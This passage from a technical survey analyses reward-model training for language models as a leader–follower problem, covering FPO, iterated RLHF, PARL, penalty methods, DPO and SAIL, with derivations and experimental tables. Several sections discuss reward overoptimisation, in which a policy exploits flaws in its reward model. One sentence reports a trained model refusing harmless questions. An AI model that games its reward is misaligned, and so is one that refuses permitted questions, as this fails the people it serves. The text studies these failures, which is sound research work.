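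The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy produced eight candidate answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, and training raised the probability of the candidate with the highest score, either corrected or uncorrected. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the final models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common falsehoods.

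| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The lookahead result is weak. Almost half of its comparisons were ties, and counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 52.5 per cent. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give 0.057. They trained each method only once. During training, the estimate had the same sign as the reward model's true overconfidence for 92.7 per cent of candidates, but this was evidently not enough for lookahead to match the relaxed form.

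The relaxed result is much clearer, but foresight may not fully explain it. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct served as the oracle, standing in for human judgement, and an answer's true utility rose with the probability this copy assigned to it. The policy started from the same model. Unlike the standard method, the relaxed correction gave the policy extra information about the oracle at every choice, and this information favoured answers that the starting model was likely to give. Part of the gain could therefore come from keeping the policy close to its starting model. A comparison with the starting model would help to settle this, but the evaluation compares only the three trained models with one another. In published sample answers, the relaxed model also declines some harmless questions, including one whose answer was the United Arab Emirates.

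The reward model in this experiment was also unusually rigid, because only its last layer was trained, on top of fixed features. This makes the convexity assumption far more plausible, since the Bradley–Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights. But it also limits what retraining can correct, and in the ten-dimensional experiment, collapse was worst in reward models with little capacity. If developers retrained the whole reward model, FPO might have less to correct.

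### Other evidence on repeated retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much ordinary retraining helps without a response term. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds against reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the larger model's scores turned negative once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds they stayed positive at the same distance. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every design they tried.

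Their best design pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original model each time. Pooling worked better than using only the newest comparisons, just as keeping all the data helped in the ten-dimensional experiment. Pooling also makes the reward model less responsive to the current policy, because the newest answers make up a shrinking share of its data. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering from early overoptimisation. When each round started from the latest policy and used a sample of the pooled data, average quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

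New labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues try to retrain the reward model without them. Their method reuses the original comparisons but weights each one by the probability of its two answers under the current policy divided by their probability under the starting policy. In theory, this gives the same fit as new comparisons would. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, three stages of the method won against reference summaries 73.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for standard RLHF and 43.7 per cent for DPO. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 79.8 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for standard RLHF.

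Whether the weights produce these gains is less clear. The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy rather than the original policy. In a single-seed ablation, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, while the full method reached 71.7. To limit variation in the weights, the experiments used them raised to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. Even a perfect correction would only recompute the follower. In the length example, it would set φ to 4 − L, and the policy would still settle at 3.2.

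Feedback can cause problems even without errors from a reward model. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analyse identity preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the probability that its answer beats one drawn from a sampling distribution. In their model of repeated training, a share λ of the sampled answers comes from the current policy, and an exponent α sets how closely the reference model follows the current policy. A larger value of a third parameter, b, weakens the KL penalty and so makes each update more aggressive.

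If people's preferences rank the answers consistently, and the gap between two answers widens with their distance in the ranking, a fully refreshed reference (α = 1) drives the policy to give the top-ranked answer every time. With α below 1, the policy keeps some variety, but it can come arbitrarily close to giving only that answer as bλ/(1 − α) grows. The policy loses diversity, but this is not alignment collapse, because the top answer is the one people prefer. If three answers instead beat one another in a cycle, each winning with probability 1/2 + m, the policy oscillates without settling whenever α² + m²b²λ²/3 exceeds 1. With α = 0.9 and each answer beating the next 75 per cent of the time, that happens once bλ passes about 3.

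Chen and colleagues found both patterns in computations on preferences built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They tracked probabilities over four answers per prompt and did not train a language model. They compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. This method can itself create cycles, so their counts of 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 consistent ones do not indicate how often real preferences cycle.

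The two experimental studies disagree about the reference model. Ackermann and colleagues got better results when the reference followed the policy, while Wolf and colleagues did best by returning to the original model. The number of rounds may partly explain this, because in theory a moving reference causes concentration or oscillation in the long run, and the summarisation results of Ackermann and colleagues come from only two or three stages. The penalty coefficient was also 0.05 in the summarisation experiments, whereas Wolf and colleagues used 0.0001, so their policies could drift much further in each round. For long runs, Chen and colleagues prove that the process converges to a single policy if α and bλ are both small enough, which in practice means keeping a fixed reference in the mix, sampling some answers from elsewhere and updating less aggressively.

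## Choosing a reward for an agent that will optimise it: PARL

Developers can also make the reward the leader and judge it by how a policy trained on it behaves. The length example shows that this differs from fitting an accurate reward model. A policy that maximises the score φL minus a penalty of L²/8 produces answers of length L = 4φ. A designer who anticipates this and wants the highest true utility sets φ = 1/2, so the policy settles at L = 2, where utility reaches its maximum of 4. The reward model gives this answer a score of only 1, so it is inaccurate even though training on it produces the best policy.

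In *PARL*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) applied this order of moves to RLHF, in what they believed was its first bilevel formulation. They worked with simulated robots, so the comparisons are between trajectories (sequences of states and actions) instead of written answers. Earlier methods fit the reward to comparisons as if these were a fixed dataset. Chakraborty and colleagues objected that the reward shapes the policy, which generates the trajectories being compared.

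### The designer's gradient

Let φ be the reward's parameters and θ the policy's. For a given φ, the follower chooses θ*(φ) to maximise V(φ, θ), the expected total reward in an episode, with later rewards discounted. The designer's problem is then to

maximise G(φ) = E[ℓ_φ(a, b)] over φ, where the policy θ*(φ) generates the trajectories a and b.

Here ℓ_φ(a, b) is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model, through the Bradley–Terry formula, assigns to the label that a person actually gives the pair. Changing φ changes both the predictions and the pairs, and the gradient has a term for each:

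dG/dφ = E[∂ℓ_φ/∂φ] + E[ℓ_φ · (d log π(a)/dφ + d log π(b)/dφ)],

where π(a) is the probability that the trained policy produces a. The first expectation is the direct term, which is the ordinary gradient for fitting a reward model. The second is the response term. It has the form of a policy gradient in which ℓ_φ takes the place of the reward.

The general formula for a follower's response, with ∂V/∂θ = 0 as the optimality condition, gives

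d log π(a)/dφ = −(∂²V/∂φ∂θ) [∂²V/∂θ²]⁻¹ ∂log π(a)/∂θ.

The algorithm, A-PARL, takes K policy-gradient steps on the current reward, treats the result as θ*(φ), and updates φ. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T reward updates. The proof assumes exact derivatives, a unique best policy, and a Hessian (the matrix ∂²V/∂θ²) whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

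The PARL paper argues that softmax policies, which turn a number for each action into a probability, can meet the curvature conditions. A two-action example shows the difficulty. If one action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and θ is the log-odds of choosing the better one, the expected reward is σ(θ). This keeps rising as θ grows, so no finite θ is optimal, and the second derivative shrinks towards zero. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also states that such conditions fail for common kinds of policy.

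A related problem is that when there are finitely many actions, the best policy usually picks one with certainty, and a small change in the reward leaves that choice unchanged. The policy's response to the reward is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the policy jumps where two actions tie. Later methods add an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and makes the policy change smoothly with the reward.

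### Results on simulated robots

Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy, and with PEBBLE plus SURF, a technique for using unlabelled and augmented data. They used a policy trained on the true reward as a reference. They plotted results for a two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite and for a Meta-World robot arm opening a door and pressing a button. Simulated teachers labelled the pairs according to the true reward, with some randomness, short-sightedness and mistakes.

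A-PARL's true return, averaged over five runs, approached the reference faster than either baseline's. After 500,000 steps in the simulator, A-PARL's policy opened the door, while PEBBLE's got stuck.

Chakraborty and colleagues' headline result is that A-PARL needed "up to 63%" fewer samples than a baseline to solve a task, or about 37 for every 100 in the best case. They do not specify which task, baseline or target return produced this figure. The samples appear to be simulator steps, so the figure does not establish an equal saving in human labels.

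Two details of the set-up weaken the comparison. The experiments limited SURF's augmentations, and Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that more and better ones could improve that baseline significantly. The experiments also used first-order approximations to make the computation tractable, so the results do not directly test the formula with the inverse Hessian.

### An incentive to make comparisons easy

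The objective G measures how well the reward predicts labels, not how well the policy behaves. In the length example, with squared error in place of likelihood, the score matches true utility exactly at φ = 0.8, where the policy's utility is 2.56, and at φ = 0, where the policy gives an empty answer with zero utility. A designer who cared only about accuracy would be indifferent between these two rewards and would prefer both to φ = 1/2, the reward that produces the best policy.

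Likelihood adds a further bias, because even a perfect reward model cannot reliably predict the label when people are evenly split between two trajectories. If people prefer a to b with probability p, the expected value of ℓ is at best p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is −0.69 for a 50/50 pair and −0.056 for a 99/1 pair. The response term therefore pushes the policy towards pairs with predictable labels, even if it then produces more bad trajectories. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 99/1 pair requires a reward gap of about 4.6, so two equally good trajectories cannot form one. Chakraborty and colleagues do not discuss this incentive, but it follows from their gradient.

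The response term can pull the designer away from the true reward. If people's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the designer has found the true reward, the direct term is zero because no other reward predicts the labels better on any pair. But the response term is generally not zero, because a different reward would lead the policy to generate pairs whose labels are easier to predict.

Suppose answer A's true reward is 2 higher than answer B's, so people prefer A 88 per cent of the time. The designer sets the reward gap φ, and a policy with an entropy bonus of weight 1 picks A with probability σ(φ). Some pairs contain the same answer twice, and their labels are coin flips.

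| Designer's update | Reward gap φ | Policy picks A | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct term only | 2.00 | 88% | −0.624 |
| With the response term | 1.08 | 75% | −0.590 |

The designer who includes the response term understates A's advantage by almost half, because a less decisive policy produces more mixed pairs, and only mixed pairs have predictable labels. Leaving the term out gives the true reward and the better policy. The forecaster in the coin example had a similar incentive to exaggerate.

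The robot results suggest that this bias need not dominate in practice, since A-PARL's returns under the true reward came close to the reference. The bias comes from the choice of G, not from the bilevel approach. PARL's general form allows other objectives, such as that of a designer who positions a workbench to minimise the energy a robot arm uses. The response term is what the designer needs in that case, because the leader's objective directly measures the outcome the designer cares about. An analogous objective for RLHF would be how often people prefer the trained policy's behaviour to a fixed set of reference trajectories.

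### When a zero gradient is not a best response

PARL's derivation replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal with the condition that its gradient be zero. Economists use the same shortcut, which they call the first-order approach, for principal–agent problems. In these, an employer designs a pay contract, and a worker responds by choosing a level of effort that the employer cannot observe. The economist James Mirrlees constructed an example in which the shortcut fails, and Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, use it to motivate their own method:

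minimise (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², where y maximises x·exp(−(y + 1)²) + exp(−(y − 1)²).

The follower's payoff has one peak near y = −1, with a height of about x, and another near y = 1, with a height of about 1. The leader would like x = 2 and y = 1, but once x exceeds 1, the peak near −1 is higher and the follower moves there. The leader's best option is x = 1 with the reply y = 0.957, which gives a loss of about 1. The peaks tie there, so this solution relies on the optimistic assumption about ties. An x slightly below 1 gives almost the same loss without that assumption. If x is slightly above 1, the loss jumps to about 4.8.

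The first-order approach allows any point where the follower's gradient is zero. These points form the curve x = e^(4y)(1 − y)/(1 + y). Minimising the leader's loss along this curve gives a very different answer.

| | x | y | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True optimum | 1 | 0.957 | 1.00 |
| Surrogate's solution | 1.99 | 0.895 | 0.01 |
| Follower's real reply to that x | 1.99 | −0.980 | 3.92 |

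Checking the follower's second derivative would not expose the error, because y = 0.895 is a local maximum. As Bai and colleagues point out, the true optimum is not even a stationary point of the surrogate, so a solver looking for stationary points would miss it. They propose imposing the first-order condition only on one side of the optimum. Here, limiting the search to x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5 makes the condition equivalent to actual optimisation by the follower. To use this remedy, a designer has to know roughly where the follower's reply jumps.

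The surrogate can also look correct for a long time. If x rises slowly from below 1 and the follower tracks it with small gradient steps, y stays near 0.9, as the surrogate predicts. The designer's loss looks excellent until someone retrains the follower from scratch, or with better exploration, and the follower finds the higher peak. In reward design, this corresponds to a reward that works only until the policy discovers a way to earn more of it.

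### Penalty methods

Shen and colleagues replace the first-order condition with a penalty. Their value penalty is λ times the gap between the best attainable return under the current reward and the policy's own return. In Mirrlees's example, this gap is 0.97 at the false solution, and λ = 3 is enough to move the solution back to x = 1.

This protection fails if the algorithm that estimates the best attainable return gets stuck on the lower peak, because it then detects no gap. For policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state, Shen and colleagues prove a property called gradient dominance, which rules out inferior local optima. The proof does not extend to neural network policies in general.

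Penalties also remove the need for second derivatives. *Beyond Value Functions* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the leader minimises x² + 10y and the follower minimises f = (y − x + 1)². The follower's best response is y = x − 1, so the leader's true gradient is 2x + 10. A penalty method can compute two replies for the follower. Minimising f alone gives y = x − 1, while minimising 10y + λf, which includes the leader's term in y, gives y = x − 1 − 5/λ. The derivative of f with respect to x is 0 at the first reply and 10/λ at the second. Multiplying the difference by λ gives 10, which is exactly the response term in the leader's gradient.

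Computing two followers takes extra time and memory, so Jiang and colleagues also study a simpler method that drops this difference. With this method, the leader in the example stops at x = 0 with a loss of −10, instead of reaching x = −5 with a loss of −35. They prove that the method is accurate if the leader's loss barely changes as the follower's choice varies around the best response, and report that it works well for fine-tuning language models.

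The method of Shen and colleagues still has to train a policy almost to optimality each time it updates the reward. Keeping the policy's shortfall below δ requires a λ proportional to 1/δ, and the number of updates grows with λ. The Bellman penalty, an alternative that compares the policy's choices with the values of the best available actions, requires a λ proportional only to 1/√δ.

In tests on Atari games with simulated preferences, the penalty method did better than the standard 2017 approach to RLHF on BeamRider and MsPacman. On Seaquest it reached a similar final score with more stable training. But it uses the same likelihood objective as PARL, so the incentive to make comparisons easy remains.

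Later work has mainly reduced the amount of data needed. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a penalty method whose sample requirement grows as ε⁻³, where ε is the target for the leader's squared gradient. Zeng and colleagues match this rate with a single loop that updates both the reward and the policy, changing the reward more slowly than the policy.

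*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) again differentiates the follower's response, but without a Hessian. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the best policy is a Boltzmann policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's long-run value. For a single decision, the derivative of log π(a) is the gradient of action a's reward minus the policy's average reward gradient, all divided by τ. For longer tasks, the same formula uses discounted sums of future reward gradients. If the policy network cannot represent the Boltzmann policy, more samples will not remove the resulting error.

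| Method | Source of the response | Needs a Hessian | Samples for accuracy ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Differentiated optimality condition | Yes | No bound |
| Shen and colleagues | Penalty | No | No bound |
| *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | Penalty | No | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | Penalty | No | ε⁻³ |
| Zeng and colleagues, vanishing entropy bonus | Penalty | No | ε⁻¹⁰ |
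| Saxena and colleagues | Boltzmann formula | No | ε⁻² |

Ignoring logarithmic factors, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the data required by 100 at the rate ε⁻² and by 1,000 at ε⁻³. Solving the original problem without an entropy bonus has a rate of ε⁻¹⁰, which multiplies the data by ten billion. Zeng and colleagues warn that a solution found with the bonus can be poor when judged without it. This matters less for language models, where developers usually want to keep the policy close to a reference model anyway.

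All these guarantees concern convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best reward. Most analyses also assume that the policy faces no constraints, as *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out, so they do not cover a robot that must obey a hard safety limit.

### Who leads when both sides keep learning

If developers keep retraining both the reward and the policy, which one leads depends on how often each changes. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies this for models that judge people who adapt to them. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past that filter, so the filter leads. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, a sensible spammer plans for the retrained filter.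 The spammers then lead, even though the company has more computing power and data.

Both sides can gain from this reversal. In one of the paper's examples, a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to B to raise their predictions. Suppose B = 2, the true coefficient is 1 and there is no noise. If the company leads, it expects people to shift by the full 2, so it shrinks its coefficient to 0.2. Its loss is 0.4, and people raise their predictions by 0.4. If the people lead, they shift by only 1, because they expect the company to respond to a larger shift with a smaller coefficient. The company then uses a coefficient of 0.5, which reduces its loss to 0.25, and people raise their predictions by 0.5.

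By this criterion, the reward can lead in A-PARL, because the policy takes K steps for each reward update. When developers refit the reward model after each small policy step, the policy is the slower side and can lead, as Gauthier and colleagues assume.

But the slower side gets the leader's outcome only if it takes the reaction into account. In Zrnic and colleagues' analysis, the company does this by changing its model slightly at random, waiting for people to adapt, and measuring the loss. This method needs no formula for how people respond, but it is slow. For a model with d parameters, the bound on the average excess loss after T rounds falls as √d/T^(1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds on data with one or two features, and a reward model with millions of parameters would need far more.

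If the slower side instead follows only its direct term, updating more slowly does not give it the leader's outcome. In the length example, training settles at L = 3.2 whether the policy or the reward model is slower.

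## Writing the policy's best response into the loss: DPO and SAIL

PARL and its successors have to estimate how a policy will respond to a reward, using second derivatives, penalties or extra rounds of training. But when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives its best response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitutes the result into the loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a replacement for both stages of RLHF, so that developers train one network on one loss instead of fitting a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning.

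DPO therefore substitutes a formula for the follower's best response into the loss. It also trains on a set of comparisons that stays fixed as the policy changes. These are separate simplifications, and the formula can be exact even when the comparisons leave much of the policy undetermined.

### Deriving the DPO loss

For a given prompt and reference model π_ref, the KL-penalised objective of a policy π is

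E[r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a))],

where the average runs over answers a from π. The best response is

π_r(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for the reward:

r(a) = β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_r. Only the divergence depends on π. It is zero when π equals π_r and positive otherwise, so π_r is the unique optimal policy.

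Computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, so developers cannot use the formula for π_r directly. But Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. The constant β log Z therefore cancels, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

σ(β log(π_r(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π_r(b)/π_ref(b))).

A language model can compute every probability in this expression. DPO replaces π_r with the policy being trained and maximises the likelihood of people's choices. If they preferred answer w to answer l, the loss is

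−log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))).

The policy's implicit reward for answer a is β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). Suppose people prefer A to B 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards also differ by 2. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the trained policy gives A about 7 times as often as B with β = 1, and about 55 times as often with β = 1/2.

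Each gradient step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l. The size of the step is proportional to the probability the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order, so pairs the policy already ranks correctly have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

### When the substitution is exact

With a fixed dataset, the loss for fitting a reward model does not depend on the policy, so RLHF has no response term to omit. Developers can fit the reward model first and then train the policy. DPO reaches the same policy in one step if several conditions hold.

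People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise, β log Z may not cancel. If their preferences form a cycle, no reward function can represent them.

The policy network must also be able to represent π_r. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and RLHF have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the network can represent the best policy. If the network cannot represent that policy, the methods compromise differently, with DPO fitting the comparisons in the dataset as well as it can and reinforcement learning maximising the average score of the policy's own answers.

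The reference model must give every relevant answer a positive probability, because the formula divides by that probability. Language models usually satisfy this condition, but a good answer may be so improbable that it never appears in the data.

Finally, the comparisons must connect the relevant answers, either directly or through other answers. If people compare A with B and B with C, the reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Each compared pair also needs enough labels to estimate its gap. If every label favours A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as the ratio of A's probability to B's grows, so no finite ratio minimises it, however large β is.

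### An answer that nobody compared

Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three answers, A, B and C. People compare only A with B and prefer A 88 per cent of the time. With β = 1, all three policies below minimise the DPO loss.

| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C almost never given | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0.365 |
| C unchanged | 59% | 8% | 33% | 0.365 |
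| C dominant | 1.8% | 0.2% | 98% | 0.365 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, relative to the same ratio in the reference model. The policy can therefore shift probability to C without raising the loss, as long as that ratio stays the same. C's reward appeared in the derivation only through Z, so the cancellation that makes DPO computable also removes C's reward from the loss. In the last policy, A is much less likely than in the reference model, although people prefer it to B.

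RLHF has no data on C either, but its reward model still gives C a score, and the KL penalty applies to the whole policy. If the score is halfway between those of A and B, the policy gives C 24 per cent of the time. To reach 98 per cent, the reward model would have to score C about 4 points above A. Reward models can make errors of that size, as the length example showed, but without such an error the KL penalty keeps C below 98 per cent. According to Swamy and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2024) proved more generally that DPO and similar methods need data with better coverage than online RLHF does, because they otherwise cannot keep the policy close to the reference model.

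In practice, how often the policy gives C depends on the network. If each answer had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise A's, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. The policy would then give C 24 per cent of the time, as it would with the halfway reward. In a neural network, however, the scores depend on shared parameters. If A is longer than B and C is longer still, a step that raises A's score may raise C's even more, and nothing in the loss counteracts this.

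### Offline and online preference training

Online training fills such gaps by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers. A reward model usually supplies the labels, so online training can use the same human comparisons as DPO, which is offline.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on four datasets, using policies with 770 million parameters and an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. Both versions minimised the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss and differed only in where the answers came from. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons, and its best results were better on all four datasets.

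Better coverage did not fully explain the gap. Tang and colleagues saved every comparison from an online run and used them as a fixed dataset. Training on them in their original order reproduced the online run, but shuffling them at random made the results barely better than those from the ordinary offline dataset, except in one of the four tasks. Answers from a strong, fully trained policy did not help much either. A policy seems to benefit most from comparisons of answers it is currently likely to give, although a little shuffling did no harm.

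Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that removing the separate reward model does not remove overoptimisation. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three offline losses, DPO, IPO and SLiC. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With weak KL penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate well, so developers would need to judge the models' answers to know when to stop training.

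The 2024 paper attributes this decline to an under-constrained objective, the problem that answer C illustrates. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to the decline. Smaller models' implicit rewards also followed answer length more closely, which suggests that limited capacity makes a policy extrapolate from simple features.

Both groups also saw the preferred answers become less probable during training, as A does in the last row of the table. This does not necessarily mean that training has failed, because developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so almost any change makes those answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as the probabilities fell and declined only later.

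In 2025, Swamy and colleagues matched the two versions even more closely. They also used Reddit summaries, and trained both versions with the DPO loss from the same starting model for the same number of steps. The offline version learned from human comparisons. For the online version, they drew 25 summaries per post from the policy, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same human comparisons, and trained on the best and worst. Online training led by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used less human data.

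This is puzzling, because the reward model can contain no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. DPO has to learn the policy directly, while RLHF first learns the simpler reward model and then searches for a policy that scores well under it. Even if the formula linking the reward to the policy is exact, the reward can be easier to learn from limited data.

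Several results support this explanation. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO policies did. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among summaries about as well as larger ones. The advantage of online training shrank to about 1 point when the summaries had only two words, and it disappeared when ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human-written summary, replaced the usual judgements of quality. To predict a ROUGE-L score, a model would need to know the human-written summary, and it could then write that summary itself.

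Coverage could also explain the two-word result, because shorter summaries leave fewer possible answers uncompared. The ROUGE-L result is harder to explain that way. But both experiments changed the task as well as the difficulty of judging it, so they support the explanation based on that difficulty but do not settle it.

Results from 2026 follow the same pattern. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that, on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, DPO's accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising while its win rate peaked and then fell. In RLHF, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together, at least over the range of training tested. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO, which collects new comparisons between rounds, consistently beat offline DPO. It also found that a separate preference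 model was more accurate on generated answers than the policy's implicit reward, which fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation.

### The case for a fixed dataset

DPO is nevertheless a strong default when computation or engineering time is scarce. RLHF trains several models and generates text throughout training, while DPO needs only the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. In the original tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With little tuning, it also matched or exceeded existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

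DPO is also more stable than reinforcement learning, which estimates its gradient from the scores of a few sampled answers and so makes noisy updates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO computes its objective from the data without this noise, and that the answers can come from any model. It also warns that no theorem guarantees a higher expected reward when the DPO loss falls. Because DPO learns directly from human labels, it also avoids the errors that a reward model makes when it labels unfamiliar answers.

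Some comparisons may overstate the benefit of online training. Swamy and colleagues tuned offline DPO carefully and got much better results than earlier papers had reported. Online training still did better in their experiments, but comparing a well-tuned online method with an untuned offline one will show a larger gap than the choice of data can explain. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training often works better, but argues that offline methods still deserve study, especially with losses that go beyond DPO's.

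The savings are greatest when each answer is expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies DPO to agents that do long research tasks, to avoid the high cost of online reinforcement learning. Its developers had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times, asked a stronger language model to score the attempts, and paired the two best with the two worst. This produced about 21,000 pairs. The dataset is fixed, but at the start of training it is close to what the policy would produce, and Tang and colleagues found that such data reliably improved offline training.

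### SAIL and the policy's effect on its own data

Once the policy generates the answers that people or a reward model compare, fitting the reward becomes a true two-level problem, the one that PARL poses. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, reduce it to one level by making the same substitution as DPO. SAIL, short for self-improving alignment, maximises

J(θ) = E[F], with F = log σ(β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/π_ref(l))),

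where the policy π, with parameters θ, generates both w and l. For a single pair, F is just the negative of the DPO loss. As in PARL, the gradient also has a term for the change in which pairs appear:

dJ/dθ = E[∂F/∂θ] + E[F · (∂log π(w)/∂θ + ∂log π(l)/∂θ)].

The first expectation is the ordinary DPO gradient, computed on new answers. The second is the response term, which PARL computes using the inverse of a Hessian. In SAIL, the reward and its best response share the same parameters, so backpropagation is enough.

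Ding and colleagues interpret the response term as encouraging diverse answers and efficient exploration. It also inherits PARL's incentive to make comparisons easy.

SAIL can avoid asking people to label new answers by letting the policy label pairs according to its own implicit reward. The labels then depend on θ too, which adds a third term to the gradient, E[F · ∂F/∂θ], multiplied by the share of labels that the policy supplies. Ding and colleagues tested three variants that each mix new data into ordinary DPO training. They first trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5-0.5B on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

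| Variant | Source of answers | Source of labels | Extra gradient terms | Gain in win rate over DPO | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | Dataset | Policy | Label term | 3.9% | 12% |
| DPP | Policy | Policy | Response and label terms | 11.6% | 86% |
| DPR | Policy | Reward model | Response term | 11.4% | 189% |

They then trained two larger models on UltraFeedback, a dataset for improving general answer quality. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. It also scored the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions.

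| Training | Phi-3 (3.8B) win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 (8B) win rate | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 8.26 | 34.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 8.44 | 39.1% | 8.05 |
| SAIL-DDP | 40.9% | 8.15 | 36.4% | 8.08 |
| SAIL-DPP | 46.7% | 8.55 | 50.4% | 8.33 |
| SAIL-DPR | 42.3% | 8.37 | 47.2% | 8.61 |

The variants that use new answers clearly beat DPO on win rate, but the differences on MT-Bench are small. DDP, which uses only the answers in the dataset, helped Phi-3 but did worse than DPO on Llama-3. DPR also got the highest reward-model scores, but the same model had supplied its training labels, so these scores are weaker evidence than the win rates.

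### Fresh answers or the extra gradient?

The SAIL results do not show that the response term helps. The main baseline is offline DPO, which sees no new answers, so each comparison with DPP or DPR changes both the data and the gradient. A cleaner test would compare SAIL with online DPO on the same share of new answers. Online DPO normally omits the response term. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes each update as sampling answers from the current policy and following the gradient of the loss on those answers.

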